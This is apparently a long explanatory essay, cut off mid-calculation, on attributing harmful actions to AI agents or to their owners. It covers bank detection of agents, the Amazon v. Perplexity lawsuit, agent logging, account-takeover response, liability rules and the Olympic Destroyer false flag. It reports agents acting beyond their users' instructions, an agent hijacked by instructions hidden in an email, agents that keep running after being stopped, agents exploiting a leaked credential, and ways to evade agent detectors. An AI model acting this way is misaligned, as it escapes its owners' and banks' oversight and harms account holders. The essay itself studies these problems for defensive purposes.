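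Measuring the error rate requires a list of the addresses that someone really controlled. When the police seize a service's servers, its database may contain such a list. Suppose the list has 1,000 addresses, and the software had put 800 in the service's group, 796 of them correctly. The true-positive rate would be 79.6% and the precision 99.5%. Both figures matter, because software that groups addresses cautiously can be right about nearly every address it includes and still miss about a fifth of the service's addresses.

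Nick (2015) ran this kind of test in *Data-Driven De-Anonymization in Bitcoin*, using leaked data instead of a seized server. A privacy flaw in some wallet software had revealed which addresses belonged to each of more than 37,000 wallets. Starting from one address, the shared-input rule found on average about 69% of the addresses in the same wallet. Most of these wallets were on people's own devices over a decade ago, so the figure may be quite different for a large mixing service or an agent that makes a new address for every payment.

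Even a perfect group shows only which keys signed together. If Mara and her agent shared a wallet key, as they shared her bank login, an investigator would still need the agent's logs or the device that signed the transaction to tell which of them sent a payment.

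## AI agents inside customers' bank accounts

When police find Mara's bank account, they still have to work out whether she, her agent or a thief was using it, and her bank may not know. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major American banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Most had entered with the customer's own login and permission. The banks hadn't agreed to this, and most of them require customers to log in themselves. In these reports, "unauthorised" therefore usually means unauthorised by the bank.

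A few banks had tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. But many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity. One executive said it was hard to tell one agent from another, or to know whether an agent had a customer's permission or had broken in.

Mills relies mostly on unnamed sources and doesn't say how many agents or accounts were involved or how much money was lost. I would treat the story as good evidence that banks can't tell who is using an account, but as weak evidence about how often agents do harm in those accounts.

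Several banks have responded by blocking or restricting agents. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms. JPMorgan Chase said it would block them too. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it wants customers to be able to trace funds that an agent has moved. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking agents, according to Mills. Wells Fargo's position is less clear. Mills lists it among the banks trying to contain the risk, but Tom's Hardware's summary of Mills's story, *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, lists it among those blocking agents.

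A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This is consistent with the rest of the report, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password and pays her bills breaks the bank's rules without being rogue. The bank may also have had rogue agents and not recognised them.

Banks also have a commercial reason for these restrictions. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would be expensive for the banks.

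### Signals that could separate an agent from a customer

The simplest way for a bank to detect an agent is for the agent to identify itself. Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a short text that names the software, but anyone can change it. A cryptographic signature, like the one ChatGPT agent adds to its requests, is much harder to fake. Both depend on the agent's developer choosing to use them, and developers have a good reason not to if a bank blocks every agent that identifies itself.

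A bank can also examine the device and the network. Websites can read details such as screen size, fonts and time zone, which together make up a browser fingerprint. These checks work best for detecting agents that run on their developer's servers. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that ChatGPT agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri, which would be very odd for a home computer. But an agent that runs in Mara's browser may have the same browser fingerprint and home network address as she does.

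Timing and input patterns are harder to disguise. In the same study, the agent Manus left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes, far less than any person does. Other agents pasted their text or changed the contents of a field without pressing any keys. ChatGPT agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut.

The bank can create a more reliable signal by issuing a delegated token. Instead of giving the agent her password, Mara logs in on the bank's own page and approves that particular agent. The bank then gives the agent a token with limits, such as permission to see her balance but not to make payments. The agent sends the token with every request, so the bank can record the agent's activity separately from Mara's own sessions, and she can cancel the token without changing her password.

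Most banks already allow agents this kind of read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. However, read-only access doesn't allow payments, so a customer who wants an agent to pay her bills may still share her password. The bank then still has the problem of password sharing for payments, which are the transactions that matter most.

### Experiments on detecting web agents

Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven agents carried out about 1,000 sessions each, and 56 students carried out 546 in total. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested whether it could correctly label the rest as human or as a particular agent.

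The classifier's F1 score was 0.82 when it had only browser fingerprints, and 0.9994 when it had only typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The F1 score combines precision and the true-positive rate into one number with a maximum of 1. The bot detection sold by Cloudflare, an internet company, recognised only one of the seven agents.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare, because the researchers trained and tested their classifier on the same seven agents. Agents can also change their behaviour. Claude normally filled in fields directly, but it pressed keys when the researchers told the agents to type.

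With the classifier, a bank can identify which product is using an account. This would help with the executive's complaint about distinguishing agents, but the classifier would not distinguish Mara's copy of a product from a thief's copy of the same product.

For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. They first tested four detectors that could only label a session "human" or "bot". Three mistook 30% to 39% of the agent sessions for human. The fourth caught every agent but relied on incidental features, such as missing scroll events, which the researchers consider brittle.

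When the researchers added "agent" as a third answer and trained the detectors on examples, the detectors caught every agent session, including 524 in which the agent replayed real people's mouse movements. Playwright's clicks still lacked the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces.

The people in the experiment solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell humans from bots), while the agents filled in forms, read pages and logged in. The detectors could therefore have learned to recognise the tasks instead of the agents. This is less likely because they still caught every agent after the researchers removed the features most closely connected to the task.

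The researchers didn't test agents that bypass Playwright and simulate a mouse or keyboard through the operating system. A thief who expects detection could use one, while most customers would have no reason to. So the detector may miss some of the agents that the bank most needs to find.

None of the three-answer detectors mistook a person for an agent in the main tests, which used the full set of features. Each type of detector had ten test runs of about 154 human sessions, or roughly 1,500 in total, including some repeats. Even 1,500 separate sessions without an error could not rule out a false-positive rate of 0.2%. At that rate, a bank with 10 million logins a day would wrongly flag 20,000 sessions daily. The rate could be higher for customers who use password managers, dictation software or screen readers, since these also produce unusual input.

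### Why detecting an agent doesn't show who wanted the payment

Choudhary and colleagues attribute their results to traces of the automation software, not to any sign of how an agent reasons. Even a perfect detector of this kind gives no information about whether the customer wanted the payment:

| What happened | What a perfect detector finds | Did Mara want the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara pays a bill herself | Person | Yes |
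| She tells her agent to pay it | Agent | Yes |
| Her agent misreads the bill and pays ten times too much | Agent | No |
| Her agent follows instructions hidden in an email | Agent | No |
| A thief's agent logs in with her password | Agent | No |
| A thief logs in with her password by hand | Person | No |

Suppose a bank has a million sessions in a day, of which 20,000 involve agents, and thieves are running 50 of those agents. A detector that identifies agents perfectly flags all 20,000 sessions. If the bank treats each flag as a sign of theft, 50 of the 20,000 flags are correct, a precision of 0.25%.

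That might be good enough for blocking sessions, because the other 19,950 customers can still log in themselves, but it would be a very poor reason to freeze 20,000 accounts.

To find out who wanted a payment, the bank needs evidence from outside the session. It could send the payee and amount to Mara's phone and ask her to approve them, which is close to what Bank of America wants. Her approval is good evidence if the agent can't use the phone, though someone may still have tricked her into giving it. Otherwise, the bank could ask the agent's developer what instructions the agent received. Mara could also provide the instructions, but a customer who regrets a payment has a reason to leave some out.

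### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US lawsuit concerns whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into an account, and whether the agent must identify itself. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for what to do next. The customer's browser handles all communication with Amazon, so Amazon receives what looks like an ordinary visit. Perplexity receives the screenshots and, where the task requires it, the customer's instructions. If a purchase were fraudulent, Perplexity could easily have better evidence than Amazon about who had wanted it.

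Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It alleges that it had told Perplexity to keep Comet out of its store and that agents there had to act openly. Amazon says it then set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity had also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

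According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying a smaller company and threatening users' freedom to choose an assistant. In court, Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Amazon answered that the assistant does far more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had said it behaves like an efficient human shopper.

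I think both sides have a reasonable complaint. If Comet identifies itself, Amazon can block it, and customers lose the choice to use it. If it doesn't, Amazon can't tell the customer from the agent, and anyone who later investigates a theft will have the same difficulty.

On 9 March 2026, the trial court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either hacking law, because both apply to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), and concluded that the customer,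 rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court left this decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision is narrow, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways or whether an agent must identify itself, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. For now, Perplexity has a strong defence against the hacking claims when the customer is the one accessing Amazon. But the customer's permission may not override a contract in which she agreed not to use an agent.

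Commenting on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says Amazon might have claims against the customers instead if they are the ones accessing the site. He worries that people could expose themselves to legal action without realising it, but also sees why a website's clear refusal to admit agents should matter.

Amazon has since shifted its argument towards contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), it filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could be important if it concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the August decision depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's directly.

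The previous evening, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse, complaining that it does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use credentials from secure storage without seeing them. If so, that protects the password from the agent, but a website that receives the correct password still can't detect that an agent used it.

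The August decision may not protect every agent that enters a bank account. Comet runs on the customer's computer, while ChatGPT agent and Manus run on their developers' servers. Ropes & Gray warns that courts may reach a different result when a company's system communicates directly with the website. Even if a court holds that "the user" accessed the account, it still needs evidence of whether that user was Mara or a thief with her password.

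### Agents behind a company's service account

Mara's employer has a similar problem in its own systems, where her agent and four other programs share a service account, much as OpenAI's agents shared an Artifactory credential. Giving the retention agent its own account would not close all the gaps between agent and principal that Reid and colleagues describe. If Mara's colleague Tom also gives it tasks, the log identifies the agent but doesn't record whether Mara or Tom assigned the task. The company may also give the agent an identifier but never record who is responsible for it.

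Relying on the agent's own account of whose task it was doing would be unwise. Developers train most language models to work with one user at a time, so the models do not reliably track which information belongs to whom. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of multi-party meeting summaries, despite explicit instructions to protect privacy.

A better approach is for the company to record both the agent and its principal for each task. Here is how one threatening message might appear in the employer's current log:

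```
02:14:09 account=svc-retention action=send_message customer=48213
```

With a record of the agent and the principal, the entry for the same message might be:

```
02:14:09 account=svc-retention agent=retention-agent instance=07
         owner=mara principal=tom task=T-5521
         action=send_message customer=48213
```

If the employer has only the shorter entry, it can stop the threats by cancelling the service account, but this also stops four programs that weren't involved. It will probably suspect Mara, since she built an agent that sends similar messages.

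The longer entry shows that instance 07 sent the message while working on a task for Tom. The employer can stop that instance and leave the others running. It can also look up task T-5521 to see what Tom asked for, and find every other message sent for that task. Mara is still responsible for how she set up the agent, but she didn't assign this task.

This doesn't prove that Tom wanted to threaten anyone. He may have told the agent to reduce cancellations, or someone may have stolen his login. The employer should keep the text of the task and a record of the login used to create it.

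The entry is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. If the agent fills in the "principal" field itself, it can enter anyone's name. Reid and colleagues recommend managing agents through the company's existing identity system and giving them their own permissions instead of borrowed credentials. That system could then fill in the names of the agent and the principal, and the agent couldn't edit them.

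When one agent delegates work to another, the log needs to include which agent made the request. Suppose Tom's scheduling agent isn't allowed to message customers, so it passes the task to the retention agent. If the retention agent accepts the request without checking, the log may contain only the retention agent's name and its usual owner. Reid and colleagues recommend checking at every sensitive action that the principal has authorised it. If the log also identifies the requesting agent, the employer can trace the message back to Tom's agent.

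An agent may also start other agents, which can keep running after the employer stops the original one. If the log records which instance started each new one, the employer can find and stop them all. Without that record, the threats may continue through the same service account after the employer has stopped instance 07, and Tom may get the blame for ignoring an order to stop.

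## Hijacked accounts and their innocent owners: how banks respond to account takeover

In what banks call account takeover, someone gains control of a customer's account without permission and uses it. The bank has to stop the thief without shutting out the customer, whom it usually treats as a victim. Banks dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed, and their response is probably the closest existing model for dealing with a harmful agent in somebody else's account.

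Most account takeovers start with tricking the owner. The FBI's public warning *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (November 2025) describes criminals who pose as bank staff and talk customers into revealing a password and a one-time code. Others buy search advertisements that lead to a copy of the bank's website. Once inside the account, they quickly wire the money to accounts they control, many of them linked to crypto wallets. They often change the password too, which locks out the owner.

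### From the alert to the refund

Suppose that Mara lives in the United States and a thief's agent enters her account early on a Saturday. Her bank might have these records:

| Time | Device | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:10 | Mara's phone | Checks the balance |
| Saturday 02:14 | Unknown rented server | Changes the password |
| Saturday 02:16 | Unknown rented server | Adds six payees and sends each $1,000 |
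| Saturday 08:30 | Mara's phone | Fails to log in three times |

The bank may learn of the takeover from its fraud software, which detects six new payees added in the middle of the night, or from Mara, the account's owner, when she can't log in. The bank then puts a hold on outgoing transfers to protect the remaining money.

The bank then has to reach Mara through a separate channel that the intruder is unlikely to control. A message in the banking app could go to the thief. A call to a phone number that Mara registered years ago is safer, as long as nobody changed it overnight. Mara also has to be careful, since the caller may be another thief. The FBI advises customers to hang up, look up the bank's number and call it themselves.

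Mara and the intruder both appear in the records as Mara, so the bank goes through the sessions with her and asks which were hers. She recognises the balance check and the failed logins, but not the sessions from a rented server. The bank can attribute those sessions to the intruder and look for earlier visits from the same server. The password change also suggests that the intruder wasn't an agent Mara had set up herself, because her own agent would have little reason to lock her out.

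Next, the bank ends every open session and gives Mara new credentials. It needs to do both because an open session may stay active after a password change. It should also cancel any access the intruder approved for other apps.

Mara still has to buy food while this goes on. The bank can limit the hold to payments to new payees so that her rent goes out as usual, let her withdraw cash at a branch with identification, or move her remaining balance to a new account.

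Meanwhile, Mara's bank asks the six receiving banks to return the money. The FBI tells customers to request a hold-harmless letter at the same time, in which the sending bank agrees to cover the receiving bank's losses if the return is a mistake. The letter makes it easier for the receiving bank to act quickly, but it doesn't protect an innocent customer whose money the bank sends back.

Finally, the bank investigates and decides whether to repay Mara. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, normally gives the bank ten business days. The bank can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits Mara's account with the disputed money, which she can spend in the meantime. She may therefore get her money back before anyone knows who took it.

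### How much money the FBI manages to freeze

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, an average of roughly $77,000 per complaint. The November warning reported more complaints since January, over 5,100, but lower losses of $262 million. The FBI may have reclassified some complaints between the two publications. Both counts leave out victims who never reported to the FBI.

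The FBI also helps stop transfers through a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The victim files a complaint with the transaction details. If the case meets the criteria, an FBI team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. If the team learns the money has moved to another bank, it asks that bank to freeze it too. When the money has gone abroad, the team works with FinCEN and foreign police.

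In 2025 the team started this process for 3,900 incidents, in which criminals tried to steal $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of that, or 58%. That rate covers only the cases the team took on, out of more than a million complaints of all kinds. The frozen money equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported that year, and it still has to be returned to its owners.

The 58% figure combines account takeover with other frauds, so the rate for takeovers alone may be quite different. Takeovers can be especially hard to stop because the thief may send 50 or more payments at once to different accounts at several banks. Each payment needs its own freeze, and each freeze could affect someone who didn't know the money was stolen.

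In one FBI case, a fraudulent email led an elderly homebuyer in Missouri to wire more than $1.3 million to the wrong account in March 2025. The bank froze the money and found that other victims had paid into the account. But the account's owner was also the victim of a scam, in which someone "overpays" and asks for the difference back. The scammers had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

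The freeze was still worthwhile. It targeted the right account, even though the account's owner was not the thief. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account after a similar fraud. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

Whether Mara gets a refund depends on how Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer. According to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. But if the customer gave that person the means of access, such as a card or a code, the person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

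The official commentary uses the example of a family member or co-worker. If Mara gives her brother her login to pay a $100 bill and he sends himself $6,000, she is fully liable. But the exception doesn't apply if a thief got the login from her through fraud or robbery.

A customer loses little to an unauthorised transfer if she reports it quickly. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her loss to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her login, and usually to $500 if she takes longer. If an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can lose everything the thief takes after the 60 days, if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented it.

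Two hypothetical agents send the same payments from Mara's account. Each sends $6,000 on Saturday. In each case, Mara discovers this on Monday morning and immediately tells the bank to stop the agent, but it sends another $2,000 that afternoon.

In one case, a thief's agent used Mara's stolen login to take $8,000. The whole amount is unauthorised, so she loses at most $50 and the bank has to cover the rest.

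In the other case, Mara gave the agent her login and told it to spend no more than $100 on text-message credit. If the law treats the agent as it would treat her brother, she loses the $6,000 it sent before she told the bank, and the bank covers only the $2,000 that left afterwards. If she had waited until Tuesday to call, she would have lost all $8,000. Telling the agent to stop, or deleting it, doesn't count as telling the bank.

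| How the agent got access | Mara loses | The bank loses |
|---|---:|---:|
| A thief stole the login | $50 | $7,950 |
| Mara gave it to a fake agent run by a thief | $50 | $7,950 |
| Mara gave it to a real agent that exceeded its instructions | Probably $6,000 | Probably $2,000 |
| A thief stole it from the real agent | Disputed | Disputed |

When a thief steals the login from a real agent, the text of the rule seems to favour Mara, because she never gave the thief access. But her bank may argue that she accepted the risk by sharing her login.

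These protections have other gaps. Regulation E covers accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes, so it wouldn't protect Mara's employer. Coverage of wire transfers is disputed. *EFTA Coverage of Modern Consumer Wire Transfers* (Gygi, 2025) describes a perceived loophole that leaves customers with the full loss when thieves use online banking to send a wire. New York's attorney general argues that the EFTA does cover parts of that process.

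### Whether an agent is a "person"

A law firm and a trade group for retail banks disagree about how clearly the exception applies to AI. Goodwin's legal alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the question between customers and banks largely settled. It argues that customers who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows, unless they told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concludes that it is unclear at best whether the exception covers agents.

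The exception applies to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't qualify. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, a court could find that Mara gave her login to the developer, which is an organisation. If it runs on her own laptop, she may not have given her login to anyone.

That might not help her, though, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it. If the agent is Mara's tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's assistant under a different law, a court could decide that she sent the money herself. She could lose the $6,000 whether or not the agent counts as a person.

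Mara could also argue that the bank made an "incorrect" transfer, another kind of error that banks may have to correct. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly end up covering the mistakes of AI agents. But if the bank sent the exact amount requested to the payee requested, it is hard to see what it did incorrectly.

The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the bank has to prove a transfer was authorised. The bank's records may not show whether Mara gave the agent her login. She may know, but telling the truth could cost her nearly $6,000. Customers therefore have a reason to hide the agents that investigators need to find, which makes attribution harder.

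### Who wants whom to pay

In November 2026, several large American banks told customers that they would be responsible for their own AI agents. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act if the customer gave it access, even if someone hacks the agent. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms. Wells Fargo's new terms followed on 24 November. They make customers responsible for how their agents behave with their money, according to *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

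Regulation E allows a bank's agreement with a customer to reduce the customer's liability below the federal limits, but it has no matching provision for increasing it. If a thief steals Mara's login from her agent's developer, she could argue that the thief's transfers are unauthorised regardless of Citi's terms. Lawyers expect such disputes to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

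Banks can reasonably defend these terms, because they didn't choose the agent and may not be able to see its instructions. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders said that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. But a customer is hardly better able to judge whether an agent will resist an attack, and she can less easily afford the loss.

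Consumer advocates want banks to bear more of the cost of payment fraud in general. *Fraud in Focus* (2025), testimony from the National Consumer Law Center, recommends updating the federal law and splitting losses between the sending and receiving banks. It argues that banks will do more to protect customers if they can't make customers absorb the losses. Splitting losses from fraud by AI agents in this way would give the receiving bank a reason to look harder at an account that suddenly takes in money from dozens of strangers.

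Regulators have mostly left the question open. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. In September, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability, fraud and sign-in checks as unsolved problems for agents that shop. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson said it was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

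Private rules are developing faster. Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for the actions of companies that provide payment agents, according to Chargeflow. They also require those companies to get the cardholder's consent and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. These records could help show what a customer asked for. The Consumer Bankers Association favours such private rule-making and thinks new legislation may be unnecessary.

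### When the intruder is the owner's own agent

The takeover routine suits cases involving AI agents because the bank can act before anyone identifies the agent or its principal, and the owner quickly gets her account back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a user's leaked storage credential, and that user would have needed the same treatment.

But the routine assumes the intruder is an outsider. Suppose the agent in Mara's account is her own, and instructions hidden in an email have redirected it. It runs in the browser on her laptop, so the bank's records show her usual device and home network. When she reviews the sessions with the bank, she may not be able to tell which were hers.

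Changing the account owner's password may do little to keep the agent out. If her browser saves the new password, the agent can use it, and if the agent can read her email, it may be able to reset the password again. Any separate token the agent has from the bank may keep working after the password changes. Even if the bank uses a separate channel, such as text messages, to send a confirmation code, an agent with access to those messages can read it.

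The order of the steps therefore matters more than in an ordinary takeover. Mara should stop the agent or disconnect the laptop first, then change her password from another device. The bank should cancel every token on the account as well as the password, and ask her which other accounts the agent can use. In its warning, the FBI already advises victims to reset everything the intrusion may have exposed, including service accounts, certificates and other secrets. Mara also has to find the email before she reconnects the agent, or the agent may follow the email's instructions again.

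The routine can also help a guilty owner. If Mara deliberately told her agent to collect the fake cancellation fees, treating her as a victim would return the account to the person behind the fraud. The bank could instead hold only the disputed money while it investigates. If 20 customers had each paid her $200, it could hold $4,000 and leave her wages alone. This would protect most of the customers' money if she is guilty and let her pay her rent if she isn't.

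## Cyber attribution and planted evidence: the Olympic Destroyer case

Holding the disputed money gives Mara's bank time to find out who was behind the payments. But a careful thief could plant evidence that points to her. Investigators of government-run hacking have dealt with planted evidence for years. One of the best-documented cases is Olympic Destroyer, the malware that hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. It used stolen passwords to spread between computers, and it wiped files. It knocked out Wi-Fi and the Olympic website just before the opening ceremony, and it disabled ski lifts at a nearby resort.

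### Suspicion falls on three countries

On 12 February, the security company Cisco Talos published an early analysis noting similarities with NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack that the US and British governments blamed on Russia that same week. Also on 12 February, the Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese hacking groups. It found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by one of them, APT3. This overlap is weak evidence of APT3's involvement, because the tool is based on Mimikatz, a free program that anyone can download and reuse.

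Other clues pointed to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and Lazarus had used one called evtchk.bat when it robbed Bangladesh's central bank. Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus's wiper (a program that destroys files) also both overwrote only the beginning of large files. Cisco Talos considered the wiper code the better clue, but noted that descriptions of both features were already public. Recorded Future, another security company, found small overlaps with so many groups that it suspected someone had mixed them on purpose.

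In late February, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to CyberScoop, the Post also reported that Russia had tried to make North Korea look responsible. The officials were anonymous and gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

### How Kaspersky found the forgery

The clue that looked most convincing was in the wiper's Rich header, a record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program. It lists which tools built the program and how many pieces each contributed, so it can be a fingerprint of the programmer's setup. On 13 February the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed that the wiper's header was identical to one in Lazarus malware. It matched no other file that Kaspersky knew of.

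Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s. But the program began with a routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces, and it referred to a Windows file that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, its header was completely different from the wiper's, because somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the wiper.

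Kaspersky also found another version of the wiper with a genuine header. This version had a timestamp of 10:42 GMT on the day of the attack and no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting computers down. Kaspersky suspects that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

Kaspersky published its findings on 8 March. Its researcher Vitaly Kamluk said that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before, but the attackers had bet that someone would find it (ITPro's *Kaspersky*). Attackers may therefore forge even obscure clues.

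Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* quotes another Kaspersky researcher, Igor Soumenkov, as saying the company had "100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group". That goes too far, because although the forged header is worthless as evidence against Lazarus, the group could have planted a fake clue against itself in order to be cleared. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* concedes this possibility but gives other reasons to doubt it. One is that Lazarus had no obvious motive, since Kim Jong-un's sister attended the opening ceremony. Another is that Lazarus normally protected its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". The password is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that spreads on its own has to carry its password with it, so a long one would add little protection.

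### From the malware to six Russian officers

Kaspersky also followed the attackers' infrastructure through several countries, none of which was Russia. Logs from an infected hotel led to a server in Argentina, which someone had bought through a Bulgarian reseller. The buyer used an anonymous email service and hid their real location by connecting through a VPN in Norway. A related web domain had Swedish contact details, and its email address led to a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended.

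On 15 October 2020, a US grand jury indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455, a group that security researchers call Sandworm. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020) contains several allegations that nobody could have learned from the malware alone:

- The attackers studied Lazarus malware in the months before the attack so that they could imitate it.
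- One officer, Anatoliy Kovalev, wrote a fake Olympic email on 28 November 2017, and the group sent a version of it to 29 addresses the same day.
- Another officer used infrastructure from the malware attack to create email accounts for a separate campaign against the Olympic timekeepers.
- Shortly after releasing the malware, the attackers logged in to a server in Moscow and looked for news about the attack.

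The indictment doesn't explain how investigators learned any of this. Some of it probably came from companies' account records and some from intelligence agencies. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) thanks Google, Facebook, Twitter, Cisco, several foreign governments and Britain's intelligence services for their help.

The indictment also alleges that the GRU attacked because the International Olympic Committee had barred Russia from competing under its own flag over state-sponsored doping. But the ban came on 5 December 2017, and the indictment dates the first preparations to early November, so the ban can't have started the campaign. Revenge is still plausible, because the doping dispute was already years old by November.

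The charges strongly support blaming Russia, but they aren't proof. A US grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, and the officers are presumed innocent unless convicted.

### Kinds of evidence and levels of confidence

In September 2018, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates America's intelligence agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* describes the guide as best practices for attributing attacks from incomplete or contradictory information. The guide lists five kinds of evidence: the attacker's habits (tradecraft), infrastructure, malware, intent, and reports from outside sources such as companies and journalists. It ranks habits as the most important because they are harder to change than tools. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* makes the same argument.

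The guide also defines three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | What the evidence must look like |
|---|---|
| High | Beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative |
| Moderate | Clear and convincing, with only circumstantial cases for alternatives |
| Low | More than half points one way, but there are significant gaps |

The standard for low confidence is risky if analysts apply it by counting clues. In mid-February 2018, someone who counted the clues in Olympic Destroyer could easily have blamed North Korea, because the attackers had planted clues that pointed there.

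Confidence is also different from probability. "Mara probably sent the threats" describes how likely it is that she sent them, while "low confidence" describes how good the evidence for that judgment is. Garzoni (2024), in *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*, explains that US intelligence rules forbid combining the two in one sentence, to avoid confusion. He also warns that it is hard to turn an intelligence judgment into a case that meets a court's standards.

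It helps to state confidence separately for different questions. The scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. The technical level covers how the attack worked, the operational level covers what the wider campaign looked like and what kind of attacker ran it, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. With Olympic Destroyer, analysts understood most of the malware within days. Kaspersky connected it to earlier phishing emails by March, partly because both used very similar scripts. But the US government took more than two years to publicly charge anyone.

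Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar, notes that answering the strategic question of who is ultimately responsible for an attack involves legal, policy and political issues to a very large degree, as well as facts.

### Why copied clues count only once

Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that North Korea attacked the Olympics, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then finds the file name, the wiper code and the header. She judges each clue to be ten times as likely if North Korea did it as if someone else did. If the clues are independent, she can multiply:

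$$\frac{1}{9} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = \frac{1000}{9}$$

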